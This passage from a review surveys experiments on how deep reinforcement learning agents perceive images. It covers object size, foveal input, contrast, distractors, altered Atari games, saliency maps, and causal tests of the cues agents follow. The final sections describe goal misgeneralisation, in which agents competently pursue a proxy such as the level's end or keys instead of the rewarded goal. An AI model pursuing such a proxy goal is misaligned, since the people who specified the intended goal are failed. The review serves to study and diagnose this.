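Leibo and colleagues then tested whether the size of a letter affects how quickly UNREAL learns. In a simpler task, the letter E appeared in one of two places, and UNREAL earned a reward by turning to it. UNREAL needed less practice to do this perfectly with a large E than with a small one. Slower learning doesn't mean that the network can't detect the small E.

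They suggest that weight sharing, the use of the same filters across the whole image, may be responsible. A filter with weights $w$ gives the output $y_i = w \cdot x_i$ for patch $x_i$ of the image. To decide how to change the weights, training computes how the error $L$ depends on them, which is a sum over all the patches:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_i}\, x_i.$$

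The patches covered by a reward-relevant object tend to change the weights in the same direction, so their effects add up. A larger object covers more patches and therefore changes the weights more in each update. For example, an object 10 pixels across covers about four times as many patches as one 5 pixels across. UNREAL's updates are tied to the steps of the game, so bigger changes mean faster learning per step.

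The weight-sharing account is plausible, but Leibo and colleagues didn't test it directly. Psychlab registers a response when the centre of the agent's view enters the target, so an untrained agent may hit a large target by accident more often and get more early rewards. The account also depends on the training algorithm. Some common algorithms divide each weight update by the recent size of the gradients, which would cancel much of a constant advantage for large objects. A direct test would compare UNREAL with a version that has separate weights for each patch, while keeping the area that counts as a hit the same for both letters. If weight sharing is the cause, separate weights should shrink the large letter's advantage.

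Leibo and colleagues expect the effect in any agent that has a convolutional network and ties its updates to game steps. Later work shows at least that small objects don't always prevent learning. *StarWM* (2026) tested two agents that learn to predict their environment and control a simulated running or walking body. Halving the body's height and width barely changed either agent's returns in clean scenes.

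The effect of object size can also depend on how a network learns to process images before it learns the game. *Investigating Pre-Training Objectives for Generalization in Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared pre-training methods on Atari games. Methods that hide parts of the image and train the network to fill them in did worse than the alternatives in games with small objects, and better in games with large ones. This is probably because a mask can hide a small object completely, leaving the network nothing to reconstruct it from.

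### Adding a fovea

If UNREAL learns faster about things that look large, enlarging whatever it is looking at should help. The human eye does something similar, since the fovea, the central part of the retina, samples the image most densely. Leibo and colleagues imitated this by keeping most rows and columns of pixels near the centre of the image and discarding more and more of them toward the edges. If $O$ is the original image and $F$ the reduced one, with positions counted from the centre,

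$$F(u,v) = O(\sigma(u),\sigma(v)),$$

where $\sigma$ grows slowly near the centre and faster farther out.

Suppose an image 101 pixels wide is reduced to 11. Measured from the centre, even spacing keeps the columns at 0, ±10, ±20, ±30, ±40 and ±50. A foveal version with $\sigma(u) = 2u^2$ on the right, mirrored on the left, keeps 0, ±2, ±8, ±18, ±32 and ±50. With even spacing, an object 21 columns wide takes up three columns of the reduced image, whether it is at the centre or the right-hand edge. With foveal spacing, it takes up five at the centre and two at the right-hand edge.

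The foveal method keeps the network's input the same size, so it needs no new network and no extra computation inside the network. Leibo and colleagues tested it on eight laser-tag levels, where a player usually looks straight at the important objects. They rendered the game at 168 × 168 pixels and used the method to reduce the image to 84 × 84. UNREAL did better on all eight levels with this image than with the usual 84 × 84 one.

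This is good evidence that the design helps, but not that weight sharing explains why, because the foveal version both enlarged the centre and gave the network detail that the ordinary image didn't contain. Enlarging the centre of an ordinary 84 × 84 image would test the effect of enlargement alone, since it adds no detail.

Foveal vision has had mixed results in later robots. *Eye, Robot* (2025) trained a robot to aim a camera. The robot kept an emergency-stop button in view more steadily with foveal images than with images of uniform resolution. In *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), however, foveal images reduced the success rate from 85.9% to 78.5%. The method kept the original detail around the predicted point of gaze and degraded the rest, so the robot only lost information. The authors think the robot needed the surroundings, such as the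 shape of the table, to judge positions.

*CR-Eyes* (2026) limits its Atari agent's view so that researchers can compare the agent's eye movements with people's. The agent sees only part of the screen at a time and chooses where to look from a grid of 25 positions.

### Size and resolution in later agents

Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, estimated visual acuity without a separate eye test. They used the results of 68 agents in the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which an agent has to find and reach a reward in a 3D arena. Across 69 tasks, the reward varied in size, distance and direction. Leaving out noise, their model is roughly

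$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{sees the reward}) \times P(\text{reaches it}),$$

where the first probability depends on the agent's visual ability and the reward's size, and the second on its navigation ability and the reward's position. Multiplying them means that good navigation can't make up for poor vision. The two abilities were correlated across agents, but some agents with middling scores were noticeably better at one than at the other.

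This approach needs no extra training and works on agents whose design is unknown, but its estimates are only as good as the model. Distant rewards also look smaller, but the model includes distance only as a navigation problem, so an agent that can't see them could appear to be bad at navigating.

Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026), in *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, changed the number of pixels instead. They rendered 16 Procgen games at five resolutions from 48 × 48 to 112 × 112, with the same rules and field of view, and trained five PPO agents per game in each condition. An object 4 pixels wide at the standard 64 × 64 is 7 pixels wide at 112 × 112. The gains from higher resolution were largest in games with small moving objects, such as Dodgeball and Starpilot, and in mazes with distant objects, but modest in games such as Coinrun, where large obstacles are already clear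 at the standard resolution.

How much a higher resolution helped depended on the network. With the network from IMPALA, performance on ordinary levels improved slightly up to 80 × 80 pixels and then declined. Like the standard Atari network, it has a fully connected layer with separate weights for each position. In the widest version, that layer grows from about 2.1 million weights at 64 × 64 to 6.4 million at 112 × 112. A variant called Impoola averages each feature over the whole image before this layer, so the layer has about 33,000 weights at any resolution. Impoola kept improving as resolution increased, and its best score was 28% above the IMPALA network's best. On harder levels, both networks did better at 96 × 96 than at 64 × 64.

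These results support Leibo and colleagues' conclusion that resolution alone doesn't determine acuity. But they don't give a size threshold, because raising the resolution enlarges everything in the image.

### Contrast in later agents

Selder, Beylier and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Bias in Simulated Users*, trained 247 PPO agents to control a simulated arm, each with its own combination of brightness levels. The agents had to point at a target or follow it with a fingertip. Low contrast between the target and the background did not hurt performance. In pointing, success was highest when the two had similar brightness settings. Black on black was best, but success with white on white fell as low as 70%. Contrast did matter when a stationary distractor was present.

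An agent can find a black target on a black background, but the target probably isn't invisible, since lighting in a 3D scene can leave traces of its shape. The smaller differences between conditions are uncertain because each agent had only 20 pointing trials, which gives a standard error of nearly 7 percentage points at a 90% success rate.

Selder and colleagues then froze the agents and changed the brightness. The agent trained with black on black failed at pointing after even slight changes. They suggest that it may have learned to treat any pixel above zero as part of an object, a rule that fails once the background is grey. Agents generally coped better if the target stayed darker or brighter than the background, as it had been in training. The black-on-black agent would therefore rank first if experimenters trained a new agent at each contrast, but last if they froze the agents and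 then changed the contrast.

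## What do irrelevant objects do to the agent's choices?

In the pointing experiments just described, contrast mattered when a stationary distractor was on the screen. Distractors can affect an agent in several ways, and each needs a different experiment. Extra items may make a target harder to find, so the experimenter varies their number and measures response time. An object that gives a small reward may draw the agent away from one that gives a larger one, so the experimenter records which object the agent picks. An element that shouldn't affect a decision may have predicted the right action throughout training, as the opponent's paddle does in Pong. The experimenter can detect the agent's reliance on such an element only by breaking its link with the right action.

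### Searching among extra items

In Psychlab's visual search task, the observer has to find a target, such as a magenta letter T, in an array of other items. In colour search, the target is the only item of its colour, and in orientation search, it is the only one at its angle. In conjunction search, only the combination of features is unique, like a red vertical bar among red horizontal bars and green vertical ones. The usual analysis fits a line to the response time,

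$$RT = a + b\,n,$$

where $n$ is the number of items and the slope $b$ is the extra time per item.

Leibo and colleagues reproduced a classic result with their human observer. The human's response time stayed about the same as the number of items increased in colour and orientation search, but rose steadily in conjunction search. UNREAL's response time stayed about the same in all three. Both observers found the target nearly every time.

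Psychologists often explain the human pattern by saying that a unique colour "pops out" of the display, while a conjunction forces people to check items one after another. UNREAL's convolutional layers apply the same filters to the whole image at every step, however many items there are, so the agent doesn't have to check them one by one. Leibo and colleagues therefore expected the flat line. The flat line still rules out one strategy the agent could have learned, which is to turn toward each item in sequence until it reaches the target.

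But a flat line doesn't show that extra items are harmless. Suppose each distractor has a 1% chance of looking like the target to the network. With 3 distractors, a false target appears in 3% of trials, and with 15 it appears in 14%, even if the network processes all the items at once. UNREAL's near-perfect accuracy means the items were too easy to tell apart for such errors to show. A better test would be to shrink the items until accuracy drops, then vary their number.

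### A larger object that pays less

Leibo and colleagues also gave UNREAL a choice between two objects. Turning to the target, on the left, earned a reward of 2, and turning to the lure, on the right, earned 1. Either response ended the trial. UNREAL tended to learn to pick the target when the objects were the same size, but it tended to settle on the lure when the lure was larger, which earned it half the available reward in each trial.

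They had predicted this because UNREAL learns faster about large objects. If it discovers the lure's reward first, it may stop trying the alternative. A simplified version of its learning rule shows why this is hard to undo. If the agent picks the target with probability $p$, its average reward per trial is $1 + p$. With $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the log-odds of the target over the lure, the slope that drives learning is

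$$\frac{d(1+p)}{dz} = p(1-p).$$

The product of the two choice probabilities is 0.25 when the agent picks each object half the time, but only about 0.02 when it picks the target in one trial out of 50. The target is still worth twice as much as the other object, but the agent learns this about 13 times more slowly in the second case.

The result has several possible explanations. Early accidental hits on the larger object could produce it, as in the single-target task. Episodes have a fixed length, so picking the lure would also be the better policy if it made trials less than half as long. That seems unlikely, because every trial includes turning to the central cross. And since the target was always on the left, an agent that seems to prefer the lure may just have learned to turn right. An experimenter could test this by freezing the agent's weights and shrinking the lure, which should weaken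 a preference for large objects but not a habit of turning right.

In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) trained A2C agents (A2C is a close relative of A3C) to play a modified Pong with a second ball that never affected the reward. They then gave 20 trained agents 100 trials each in which an agent could reach either ball but not both. The agents mostly went for the ball that affected the reward, but in some trials they went for the irrelevant one. In another version, bouncing the second ball off the paddle earned a reward, and agents trained on that version preferred the second ball. Swapping the balls' colours didn't change these preferences, so the agents probably told the balls apart by something else, such as their motion.

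### Why Pong's opponent is a shortcut

Because Pong's opponent follows the ball, the opponent's height on the screen roughly indicates where the ball is. The opponent's position matters for aiming a shot, but it shouldn't matter for meeting the ball.

An agent may use the opponent's paddle even when the ball is on the screen because the paddle is easier to detect. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work on shortcut learning, according to which networks tend to rely on the feature that is easiest to extract, even if another predicts the answer better. The opponent's paddle is much bigger than the ball and only moves up and down. The lure experiment suggests that size alone could make an agent more likely to rely on the paddle. An experimenter could check this by training agents with a larger ball or a smaller opposing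 paddle and measuring how much they depend on each object.

The agent's reliance on the opponent shows only when an experimenter hides the opponent or freezes it while the ball approaches the agent. Saliency maps don't reveal this shortcut because, for PPO agents, they highlight the ball and both paddles, as if the agent were considering everything it should.

The original HackAtari paper by Delfosse and colleagues includes a control for the frozen opponent. PPO agents trained on normal Pong averaged a margin of 16.0 in that game and −12.6 against the frozen opponent, where random play scores −20.1. Agents trained against the frozen opponent reached 18.1. The same kind of network can therefore learn to play the altered game well from the screen when the opponent's paddle is not a reliable guide during training.

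How bad the damage looks depends on the measure. The performance change, which compares an agent's advantage over random play before and after the game is altered, is −0.86 for the DQN that Blüml and colleagues tested in 2025, −0.10 for IMPALA, and +0.55 for the people in their study. But the people were beginners who lost both versions, by about 15 points and then by 12, so they improved only slightly. The DQN went from nearly perfect play to losing the altered version by 15 points, which is roughly a beginner's level.

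### Changes that should make no difference

The 2025 HackAtari study extends this approach to many games. Its collection has more than 224 variants of over 33 Atari games, and Blüml and colleagues tested agents on 32 of these variants, drawn from 17 games. They compared six agents that play from pixels: DQN, three related agents (C51, MDQN and i-DQN), PPO and IMPALA. The agents had trained for 200 million frames on the original games only. During the tests, the game repeated the previous action a quarter of the time instead of using the agent's choice, which prevents an agent from succeeding with a memorised sequence of moves.

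All six did significantly worse on the altered games overall. IMPALA still performed above expert human level on average, but it lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games that people also played, and the other five lost more. The table shows the changes most relevant to colours, scenery and enemies. The figures for people are averages, and a dash means the human study did not include that change.

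| Change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: player coloured red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Breakout: ball and paddle coloured red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Breakout: all bricks coloured red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 | – |
| Freeway: all cars black | 27 → 10 | 31 → 25 | 33 → 28 | – |
| River Raid: different colours | 14,030 → 439 | 16,186 → 368 | 17,421 → 721 | – |
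| StarGunner: mountains removed | 59,269 → 50,838 | 29,288 → 15,781 | 166,881 → 171,169 | 2,436 → 2,937 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Seaquest: no enemies | 5,916 → 268 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |

All three agents lost their skill when the boxer was recoloured, even though its colour has no bearing on how to box. In River Raid, new colours left the agents well below random play, which scores about 1,480 in that version. They kept choosing actions that were worse than chance, whereas an agent that had only lost track of what was on the screen might be expected to do about as well as chance.

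StarGunner's mountains are the closest thing in the table to a pure distractor. People scored about the same without them, so they probably matter little to the task. Removing them did little harm to IMPALA's and DQN's scores. PPO's mean fell by almost half, though the confidence intervals were wide and overlapping. i-DQN's score fell most clearly, from about 55,400 to 9,700. Scenery can therefore matter to one agent and not to another that learned the same game.

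The Kangaroo result needs a different explanation. The player is a mother kangaroo who should climb to her joey, but she also earns points for punching monkeys, so removing the monkeys removes a source of reward as well as a danger. Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents on this safer version from the start, for a much shorter time, and those agents also scored 0, apparently because they never got far enough to discover another reward. A frozen agent's score of 0 is therefore weak evidence that the monkeys misled it, since it had learned to earn points by punching them.

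### What the human comparison can show

Blüml and colleagues recruited their human players online. Of the 160 people who completed the study, the researchers excluded those who stopped playing or had technical problems, which left 128 (the paper's results section gives 134). Each person practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and then one altered version for 15 minutes each. Participants received £7 and could earn up to £3 more for good scores.

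People did better on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, where the change was a new maze. The agents still lost a much larger share of their score in Ms. Pac-Man than people did. DQN, for example, fell from 4,232 to 602, while people fell from 997 to 674.

The comparison is evidence that most of the games had not become harder, but it is a less reliable measure of the gap between people and agents. The people all played the altered version last, so practice could have raised their scores. They could also keep adapting for 15 minutes, while the agents' weights stayed frozen. Some may also have known what to expect, since a sample instruction page for Freeway states that all the cars are stopped.

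The choice of games also favours people. Blüml and colleagues picked variants that most agents played worse than the originals and that they expected people to play as well or better. We therefore can't use the 15 games to estimate how large the gap between people and agents would be for a typical change. Most of the players were also beginners, whose scores had little room to fall. In Boxing, they scored about zero with either colour. A fairer comparison would include people who had practised until they won comfortably, with half of them playing the altered version first.

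### Testing what a saliency map suggests

An experimenter who doesn't know which objects an agent relies on may start with a saliency map. Atrey and colleagues surveyed 46 published claims, 40 of which used such maps to explain an agent's behaviour. They then tested three hypotheses of this kind on A2C agents, using Toybox to change the games. One hypothesis was that Amidar's enemies become more salient as they approach the player, but the data did not support it.

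Another hypothesis was that a Breakout agent has learned to aim at tunnels. In one frame, the gap in the wall was highly salient. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the saliency should follow the gap when it moves. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways and also mirrored the scene, sometimes together with the ball and paddle. The saliency around the gap weakened when they shifted the bricks left and strengthened when they shifted them right, and it wasn't symmetric in the mirrored scenes. Because saliency depended on where the gap was, high saliency in one frame was not evidence that the agent had a general concept of a tunnel. This test measured saliency, not aim. Tosch and colleagues measured where a PPO agent sent the ball and also found no sign that it aimed at tunnels in general.

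The third idea concerned the score display in Amidar, which was often as salient as the player. This could make sense, because the game is deterministic. If the agent always follows the same route, the score shows how far along it is, and the agent could use it to look up the next move. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways:

- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps
- replacing it with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps
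- fixing it at one number from 0 to 200 for the whole game
- starting it at 3,000 and lowering it by 1 to 20 at every step

They repeated each change 50 times and tracked the first 1,000 steps. All four changes altered the agent's rewards from those in the original game, usually because it died earlier, and the two erratic displays (the resets and the random numbers) hurt it most. Yet the display's saliency stayed almost the same, and changes in saliency correlated only weakly with changes in reward (between 0.04 and 0.27).

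None of the three ideas held up in its original form, but the score display clearly did affect how the agent played. If the agent needed the score as a guide, a fixed display should have been about as harmful as a random one, because a number that never changes gives no information about progress. The erratic displays did more damage, which suggests instead that the erratically changing digits disturbed the network's output. In either case, an object with no role in the game influenced the agent's actions, and the map could not show how.

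### Is the altered picture just unfamiliar?

Many of these results could be due to unfamiliar input, since the agents had never seen a red boxer or a score that runs backwards. To test this explanation, an experimenter needs to make a second change that is about as unfamiliar but affects something the agent supposedly ignores.

Beylier and colleagues estimated which objects agents relied on in Breakout. They trained ten agents with each of four algorithms, A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN (a version of DQN that learns the distribution of possible returns), all with the same network design. They then used layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a network's output back to the pixels, and added up the relevance of the pixels in each object. By the end of training, the bricks accounted for about 60% of the total relevance in DQN and QR-DQN, but only about 20% in A2C and PPO.

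They then changed the colour of the bricks. As a control, they recoloured the score display and the wall above the bricks, which altered a similar number of pixels. The readout was the relative change in reward,

$$\Delta r = \frac{r_{\text{altered}} - r_{\text{original}}}{r_{\text{original}}},$$

where −1 means that the agent earned nothing. With recoloured bricks, $\Delta r$ approached −1 for DQN and QR-DQN and stayed near 0 for A2C and PPO. The control change had no measurable effect on any of them.

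Two comparisons make this a strong answer to the sceptic. DQN could cope with a similar number of unfamiliar pixels elsewhere, so novelty alone didn't cause its collapse. A2C and PPO could cope with the new bricks, so the altered picture was not inherently confusing to this type of network. Unlike in Amidar, the estimates of relevance also predicted the behaviour, but this was an easier test because it compared algorithms with large and stable differences rather than following one agent's saliency from moment to moment.

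The control isn't perfect, because the bricks and the score display differ in position as well as pixel count. The ball spends much of its time near the bricks and never reaches the score. A patch of the same size in the middle of the screen, where the ball also travels, would be a stricter control. The player scores by hitting the bricks, so only their colour is irrelevant to the game. The result therefore shows that DQN depends too much on how the bricks look, not that it should ignore them.

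The HackAtari results complicate the picture. Colouring all the bricks red left DQN's score intact in that study, although it cut i-DQN's from 259 to 103. The choice of colour might explain the difference. Atari agents usually receive grey images, in which a common formula for brightness is

$$0.299\,R + 0.587\,G + 0.114\,B.$$

In the agent's greyscale input, pure green has a brightness of 150 on a scale from 0 to 255, pure red 76 and pure blue 29. Two colours that look very different to a person can therefore be nearly identical to the agent, and the reverse can happen too. Experimenters plotting performance against colour change should choose the colours by their brightness in the agent's input.

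HackAtari's Breakout variants also include a comparison much like a matched control. PPO scored 413 when the whole wall of bricks turned red, slightly more than its usual 391, but only 4 when the ball and paddle did. The wall covers far more of the screen than the ball and paddle, so the number of altered pixels clearly doesn't explain the drop. Recoloring the ball may have made it fainter in the grey image, in which case PPO would have failed to detect a relevant object rather than been distracted.

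For Pong, the matched control would be to recolour or shift a part of the scoreboard as large as the opponent's paddle. An even better test would be to move the opponent's paddle and record which way the agent's paddle goes. If unfamiliarity alone caused the errors, the agent should play worse, but there would be no reason for its errors to follow the opponent's paddle.

### Does it help to remove the irrelevant pixels?

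If irrelevant pixels mislead agents, removing them before training should help. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* tests a method called OCCAM, which finds the objects in each frame and blanks out everything else. One version, object masks, keeps each object's appearance. Binary masks replace each object with a white box, class masks give all objects of one type the same shade, and planes put each type in a separate image. The paper compares PPO agents trained on these inputs with agents that received ordinary grey images or a list of object properties such as positions and sizes.

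All of them won normal Pong by the maximum margin of 21. The table shows how they did when the opponent changed.

| Input | Opponent still while ball approaches | Opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Grey image | −4 | – |
| Object masks | 20 | 21 |
| Binary masks | 11 | 21 |
| Class masks | 8 | 21 |
| Planes | 12 | 21 |
| List of object properties | −21 | −21 |

The masks don't remove the opponent's paddle, since it is an object. The masked agents could therefore still use the shortcut, but they relied on it much less. They still won every point when the opponent was hidden, which is strong evidence that they could play using the ball alone. The agents given a list of properties lost every point or almost every point, even though the list included the ball's exact position.

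The paper's explanation is that convolutional layers favour nearby objects, and the ball is the object that touches the agent's paddle. That could explain why the list did so badly, because a list isn't arranged by nearness. It doesn't explain the difference between masks and grey images, since both go through convolutional layers and Pong's background is almost blank. Chance may have contributed, as there were only three training runs per input, and the interval for binary masks against the still opponent extends from −2 to 20. Results for PPO agents with ordinary images also vary a lot between studies, with margins of −4, −13 and −15 in the same altered game.

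Masks are more dependable against changes of appearance, partly because a binary mask contains no colour, so a red boxer looks the same as a white one. When the player turned red in the later HackAtari study, PPO's Boxing score fell from 99 to −1 with ordinary images and from 94 to 80 with object masks, but did not fall with binary masks. Changes to how the game works still caused large losses for most agents with object-based inputs. SCoBots, which choose actions with decision trees, did best among these agents, losing less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games.

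Removing the background can also make agents depend on a layout staying the same. OCCAM's masks hide the walls of Ms. Pac-Man's maze, yet agents with object masks scored 5,880, compared with 3,174 for agents that could see the walls. The maze layout never changes, so the masked agents could learn it through play. In River Raid, where the player flies along a river and must avoid the banks, the masks hide the river too. The masked agents scored about 8,000 on the usual course, slightly more than the agent with the full image. When the river's layout changed, they scored only 2,700 to 2,930, while the agent that could see the banks still scored 6,689.

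## Does the agent follow the reward or a cue that went with it?

An agent can also learn to rely on a cue that merely accompanies the reward. Suppose the food in a training maze always lies on a red tile. An agent that heads for food and one that heads for red tiles then earn the same score, and watching them play won't distinguish them. The experimenter has to put the food and the red tile in different places and see where the agent goes. The problem resembles the one with Pong's opponent, except that here the cue stands in for the goal itself.

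### Grass, sand and a pill

Déletang and colleagues built a simple version of this test. The agent walks up a T-shaped maze, and the episode ends when it reaches the left or right end, one of which holds a reward pill. The floor is either grass or sand. Agent A trained only on mazes where the pill was always on the left with one floor and on the right with the other. Agent B trained on all four combinations of floor and pill location, so the floor gave it no information about where the pill was.

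At test, the experimenters moved the pill to the other end in a random half of the mazes without changing the floor. They also set the floor at random to measure its effect. The table gives probabilities from 1,000 rollouts, with left listed before right.

| The agent goes to | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| the pill's end, in ordinary mazes | 0.996, 0.987 | 0.996, 0.996 |
| the pill's end, when the pill moves independently of the floor | 0.536, 0.473 | 0.996, 0.996 |
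| the end that matched the floor in A's training, when the floor changes independently | 0.996, 0.987 | 0.515, 0.497 |

Let $q(f)$ be the probability that the agent goes left on floor $f$ when the pill is on the left. In ordinary mazes,

$$P(\text{goes left} \mid \text{pill left}) = \sum_f q(f)\,P(f \mid \text{pill left}).$$

The sum covers both floors, but a pill on the left only ever appears with one of them, so the other floor has a weight of zero. This probability therefore describes the agent's behaviour only in matching mazes.

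Putting the pill on the left by hand, written $\mathrm{do}(\text{pill left})$, breaks its link with the floor. Each floor then appears as often as it does overall, whichever side the pill is on. The agent still responds to any given combination of floor and pill as it did before, so only the weights change:

$$P(\text{goes left} \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{pill left})) = \sum_f q(f)\,P(f).$$

Agent A goes left with a probability of 0.996 on the floor that meant left and about 0.013 on the other floor. If each floor appears half the time, the adjustment formula gives $0.5 \times 0.996 + 0.5 \times 0.013 \approx 0.50$. Agent B goes left with a probability of about 0.996 on both floors, so its result is still about 0.996.

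The pill's position barely affects where agent A goes. The agent reaches the left end with probability 0.536 when the pill is there, and the right end with probability 0.473 when the pill is there, so in the second case it goes left with probability 0.527. Moving the pill from right to left therefore raises the probability of going left by 0.009, compared with 0.992 for agent B. Agent A's figures probably differ from 0.5 because one floor happened to come up a little more often.

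The formula can't replace the experiment here because it requires data on what the agent does when the floor indicates one side and the pill is on the other, and ordinary mazes contain no such cases. If 5% of ordinary mazes had contained this mismatch, the experimenters could have estimated the pill's effect from recordings alone, as long as nothing besides the floor was related to both the pill's side and the agent's choice.

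### A key that isn't needed and a preference for red

An agent may also pursue something that was only a means to the reward. Déletang and colleagues tested two agents in a room with a key and a door. The agent trained only with closed doors fetched the key 99.6% of the time even when the door was open. The other had trained with both open and closed doors, and it skipped the key about half the time when the door was open. Both got the reward in 99.5% of rooms with an open door, so their success rates don't show this difference.

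To measure how much the door affects the reward by way of the key, Déletang and colleagues chained two effects together. With $D$ for the state of the door and $K$ for whether the agent takes the key,

$$f(d) = \sum_k P(\text{reward} \mid \mathrm{do}(K=k))\,P(K=k \mid \mathrm{do}(D=d)).$$

For the agent that trained with both kinds of door, $f$ is 0.978 for a closed door and 0.744 for an open one, a difference of 0.234. For the other agent, the difference is 0.001. The value of 0.744 is a hypothetical success rate for an agent that fetches keys as if the door were open, while the actual doors are a mixture of open and closed. The formula isolates the path through the key, but the two rates of key-fetching already show that only one agent takes the door into account.

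In the same report, the experimenters tried to infer an agent's preference from a single choice. Two identical rooms each contained a red and a green reward, and one of the two gates opened at random. An unknown agent went through the open gate and took the red reward. The experimenters had trained one agent to collect red and another to collect green, and they assumed the unknown agent was equally likely to be either. If each trained agent takes the colour it was trained to collect with probability 0.996, the unknown agent prefers red with probability 0.996. The probability that it would also have taken red behind the other gate is $0.996^2 + 0.004^2 = 0.992$.

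This confidence comes mostly from the assumption that there are only two types of agent. An agent that always went to the same corner would also make the same choice in two identical rooms, and the calculation would classify it as red-loving. Swapping the two rewards would reveal the mistake.

### A coin away from the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports the best-known experiments of this kind. In CoinRun, a platform game from Procgen, the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, its only source of reward. In the original game, the coin is always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues trained PPO agents on 100,000 such levels, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

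These agents still jumped and dodged well, unlike the Atari agents that lost their skill when a boxer changed colour. Langosco and colleagues therefore distinguish capability failures, in which the agent dies or gets stuck, from goal misgeneralisation, in which it competently does the wrong thing. They count the two separately because an average reward would combine them.

Counting missed coins requires a baseline, since an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it. Langosco and colleagues computed how often agents would miss the coin if it were invisible. Even agents that had only seen coins at the end of the level missed the coin less often than this, so it may have attracted them a little. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports that a standard agent beat its baseline by 3.63%, but suggests that the agent may just have been better at avoiding monsters and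 lava. A cleaner test would run the same agent through the same levels twice, once with the coin visible and once with it invisible.

Agents went for the coin far more reliably when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that an agent trained with coins only in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere. Most of the test positions lay outside the training range, so the agent was doing more than interpolating.

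In Langosco and colleagues' keys-and-chests game, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the inventory display at the top of the screen. It may have learned to collect keys because they appear more often than rewards, and because in training more keys always meant more opened chests.

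### Cheese in a corner

In a third game, the agent controls a mouse in a random maze with a piece of cheese. An agent trained with the cheese always in the upper right corner later went to that corner and ignored cheese elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner and varied the region's size. Agents found randomly placed cheese more often as the region grew, but they kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

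Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of these agents, trained with cheese in the top right 5 × 5 squares. They tested it in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner at some junction. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so describing it as an agent that goes to the corner would be wrong for most of these mazes.

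The agent's choices also depended on distance. A logistic regression on three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that it would. The straight-line distance from the junction to the cheese mattered even after the regression accounted for the number of steps to get there. If the agent were weighing the length of the route, only the number of steps should matter. Mini and colleagues conclude that nearby cheese "perceptually activated" the agent's pursuit of it.

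These mazes differed in both their walls and the position of the cheese. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) kept the walls and starting point fixed and moved only the cheese, which gave 122 versions of one maze. They mapped the positions where an agent can collect the cheese. The map covers only one of eight training runs for each method, but the design is a good example of changing a single factor.

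### How many exceptions does an agent need in training?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also controlled how varied the training was. They trained agents on levels where the cue and the reward nearly always coincided, and varied the share of exceptions, $\alpha$, from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. They then tested every agent on levels where the cue and the reward were apart.

With ordinary training, agents followed the cue until about 10% of levels broke its usual link with the reward. This happened both in a cheese maze where the cue was a corner and in a version of keys and chests. In a third game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, exceptions in 1% of levels were enough to make agents go to the cheese instead of the dish. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun therefore doesn't apply to every game.

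Rare exceptions may have little effect on what an agent learns. Suppose the return in each level lies between 0 and 1, and a fraction $\alpha$ of levels are exceptions. An agent that always follows the cue loses at most 1 in each exceptional level and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. With 1% exceptions, the agent can ignore the real goal and still come within 0.01 of the best possible average, and training may stop improving it before it closes that gap. Following the cue is therefore nearly optimal in training, but this doesn't mean that an agent will learn to do it.

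One remedy is to train more on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return, a gap called regret. For an agent that always goes to the corner, these are the levels with the cheese elsewhere. When such levels made up 1% of training in the corner game, all the regret-based methods that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried produced agents that went for the cheese. The most advanced method, which edits levels and computes the best possible return exactly, worked in all three games at every nonzero share of such exceptions they tested. But the exact calculation needs a special program for each game. When the same level-editing method had to estimate the best return from the agent's own results, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys and chests game.

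### Which feature of the goal does the agent follow?

An agent that heads for the right object may still identify it by only some of its features. In another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, the goal in training was a yellow diagonal line. At test, the agent had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It took the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to pass through the line to reach the gem. The 95% interval is about 83% to 95%, so this agent clearly preferred colour to shape for this pair of objects.

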